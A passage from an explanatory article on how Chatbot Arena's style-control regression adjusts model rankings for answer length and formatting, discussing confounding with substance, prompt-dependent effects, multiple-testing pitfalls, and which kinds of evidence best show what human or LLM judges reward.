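Length was the dominant factor. If the common scale gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. The coefficient on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, because answers with lists are usually longer. The larger figure includes some of the effect of length, and the smaller one omits whatever a list contributes by making an answer longer, so neither is the single correct measure of the effect of lists.

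The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its rank on all prompts did not change. The two small models lost the most. GPT-4o-mini's high rank had surprised people, and Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributed the model's wins over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its lists and line breaks and partly to Claude's refusals.

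Refusals aren't among the four features, but they are short and have little formatting, so the coefficient on length probably includes some of the voters' dislike of refusals. Claude's rise after the adjustment may therefore be partly due to the regression treating its refusals as if they were just short answers. LMSYS mentioned words associated with refusal as another possible feature, and adding it would help to test this.

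### Does length carry substance?

The regression has one clear advantage over VibeCheck's, which could attribute a model's popularity to its habits. This regression gives each model its own strength, so a preference for strong models that happen to be wordy doesn't raise the coefficient on length. The coefficient rises when the same models do better in battles where they write more than usual for the opponent they face.

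But a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The coefficient on length would then partly reflect the effect of good reasoning on votes. Style control would remove that effect along with the effect of length itself, so a model that often explains itself well would get a rating below its real quality.

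There are good defenses of style control. LMSYS presented it as a first step, said that the analysis was observational, and published the ordinary ranking beside the adjusted one. Even if longer answers have more substance, the adjusted ranking shows which model does best when answers are about equally long, which matters to someone who has to read them. But it doesn't show which model's answers have the most substance, although LMSYS described the method as separating style from content.

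A ranking can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect wordy models to fall. Adding empty words to some answers would be more informative. When Fein and colleagues did this with a reward model that tended to score longer responses higher, the padding lowered the scores. Arena voters might react the same way, and then most of the coefficient on length would reflect what longer answers contain. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. The next extension, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, instead added the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounded, and Arena acknowledged that this analysis also "remains observational".

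Arena still uses style control, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with further features. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the regression gained two more corrections for battles that begin in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model gets when the earlier part of the chat came from the same company's model. Arena can be more confident of the first correction, because the side an answer appears on is unrelated to its quality.

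### Effects that depend on the prompt

A single coefficient averages over all the prompts in the data. Suppose the funnier answer wins 65% of the time on creative prompts and 35% of the time on coding prompts. With equal numbers of each, the coefficient on humour is zero, even though humour affects votes on both kinds of prompt. If 70% of the prompts are creative and voters' preferences stay the same, the funnier answer wins 56% of the time overall and the coefficient is 0.24.

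Arena ran into this problem in August 2025, when it noticed that style had different effects on its new search leaderboard than in ordinary chat. It made the plain ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, and also estimated them separately for each category of prompt. Separate estimates are a simple remedy when each category has enough votes.

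For LLM judges, the wording of the question matters too. Asked which of two names or numbers it "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in alphabetical or numerical order, which is a sensible reading of the question. Blumer and colleagues also found that the wording "Please identify your preferred option" sometimes gave unusual results, and nothing about that wording explains why. A coefficient estimated from a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt's wording as much as the judge's preferences.

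### Too few differences and too many tests

If the responses never differ on a feature, it gets no coefficient, and readers can easily mistake it for a feature that nobody cares about. If they rarely differ on it, the coefficient is imprecise. With 12 pairs that differ, a coefficient near zero has a margin of error of about 1.1, so the true win rate could be anywhere between 25% and 75%. Blumer and colleagues had about 12 such pairs for rare letters in names. The name with more rare letters won 97% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 68% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it would take more names to know how general either preference is. A list of coefficients is therefore more useful if it also gives the number of pairs that differed on each feature.

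Searching for features creates the opposite danger, because some useless ones will seem to predict the labels by chance. If 400 unrelated features with no effect were tested on 100 pairs, the best would typically agree with about 65% of the labels, as often as engagement did in the example. On new pairs, it would agree with about 50%. With 10,000 pairs, the best would reach only about 51.5%, so large datasets largely solve this problem. Smaller studies can split the sample, as Pope and colleagues did.

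Researchers can also use a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Blumer and colleagues ran 183 tests, so a result needed a *p*-value below about 0.0003. They also counted each pair of items once, although a model judged it 100 times, because repeated judgments of one pair provide little evidence about other pairs.

Their table shows why such care is necessary. As a baseline, they put the items in three random orders and used those orders to decide every comparison. Six of the roughly 75 resulting win rates still have a star for statistical significance. The caption says the stars are corrected for 183 tests, but at least the baseline's stars seem to be uncorrected. One of the six is a win rate of 41% over 200 pairs, which wouldn't pass the corrected test. The text also says that two models "significantly avoid"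 multiples of ten, but those results have no star in the table.

None of these precautions deals with confounding. In 10,000 pairs, the false effect of engagement would lie 30 standard errors from zero and remain significant after any correction. Arena (2026) reports 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard as of 22 November 2026. With that many votes, chance is no longer much of a concern for a coefficient like the one on length, but whether that coefficient reflects substance rather than length itself is as open a question as it was in 2024.

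### Ranking the evidence

Accurate prediction on held-out pairs is the weakest evidence that people reward a feature. In the example, engagement would correctly predict 65% of new votes even though no voter cares about it. VibeCheck's features predicted a smaller share of votes on the Arena. A failure to predict is more informative because it suggests that the feature fitted the first sample by luck.

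A coefficient that is stable across datasets is somewhat better evidence that the feature itself is rewarded. A confounder could produce such a coefficient only if it were correlated with the feature in about the same way in every dataset. Some confounders probably are, since correct answers may be longer than incorrect ones in most datasets. Coefficients can also differ between datasets when voters' tastes do not. If the engaging response is correct in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 40% in another, voters with identical tastes produce coefficients of 0.24 and −0.24. The reversals that Movva and colleagues found for jokes and informal language could have arisen this way.

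A match between a coefficient and people's stated reasons deserves a little more weight, because the reasons come from outside the regression. But someone who chose an answer because it was correct may praise its clarity instead. Stated reasons are most useful when they contradict a coefficient.

Controlled edits give much stronger evidence than any of these, because they break the link between a feature and whatever usually goes with it. In the example, making a response more engaging without changing its content would leave the win rate at 50%. The edit must change only the intended feature, and the result applies only to the judges tested, so far mostly reward models and LLMs. Testing people this way would be feasible, since about a thousand votes on padded and unpadded versions of the same answers would measure the effect of padding to within three percentage points, which the Arena's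 nine million ordinary votes can't do.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence of what a model will learn from the data, which is a different question from why voters chose as they did. Swapping labels and training again, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals, shows an effect on the trained model whatever the voters had in mind. This is more useful than edits to a developer deciding whether to use a dataset, but it adds very little for someone studying voters.

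Even retraining doesn't isolate a single feature, because swapping the labels on refusals also swaps them on short answers and apologies. Scoring edited answers with both the old and new models would show which of these features the new model had learned to score higher.
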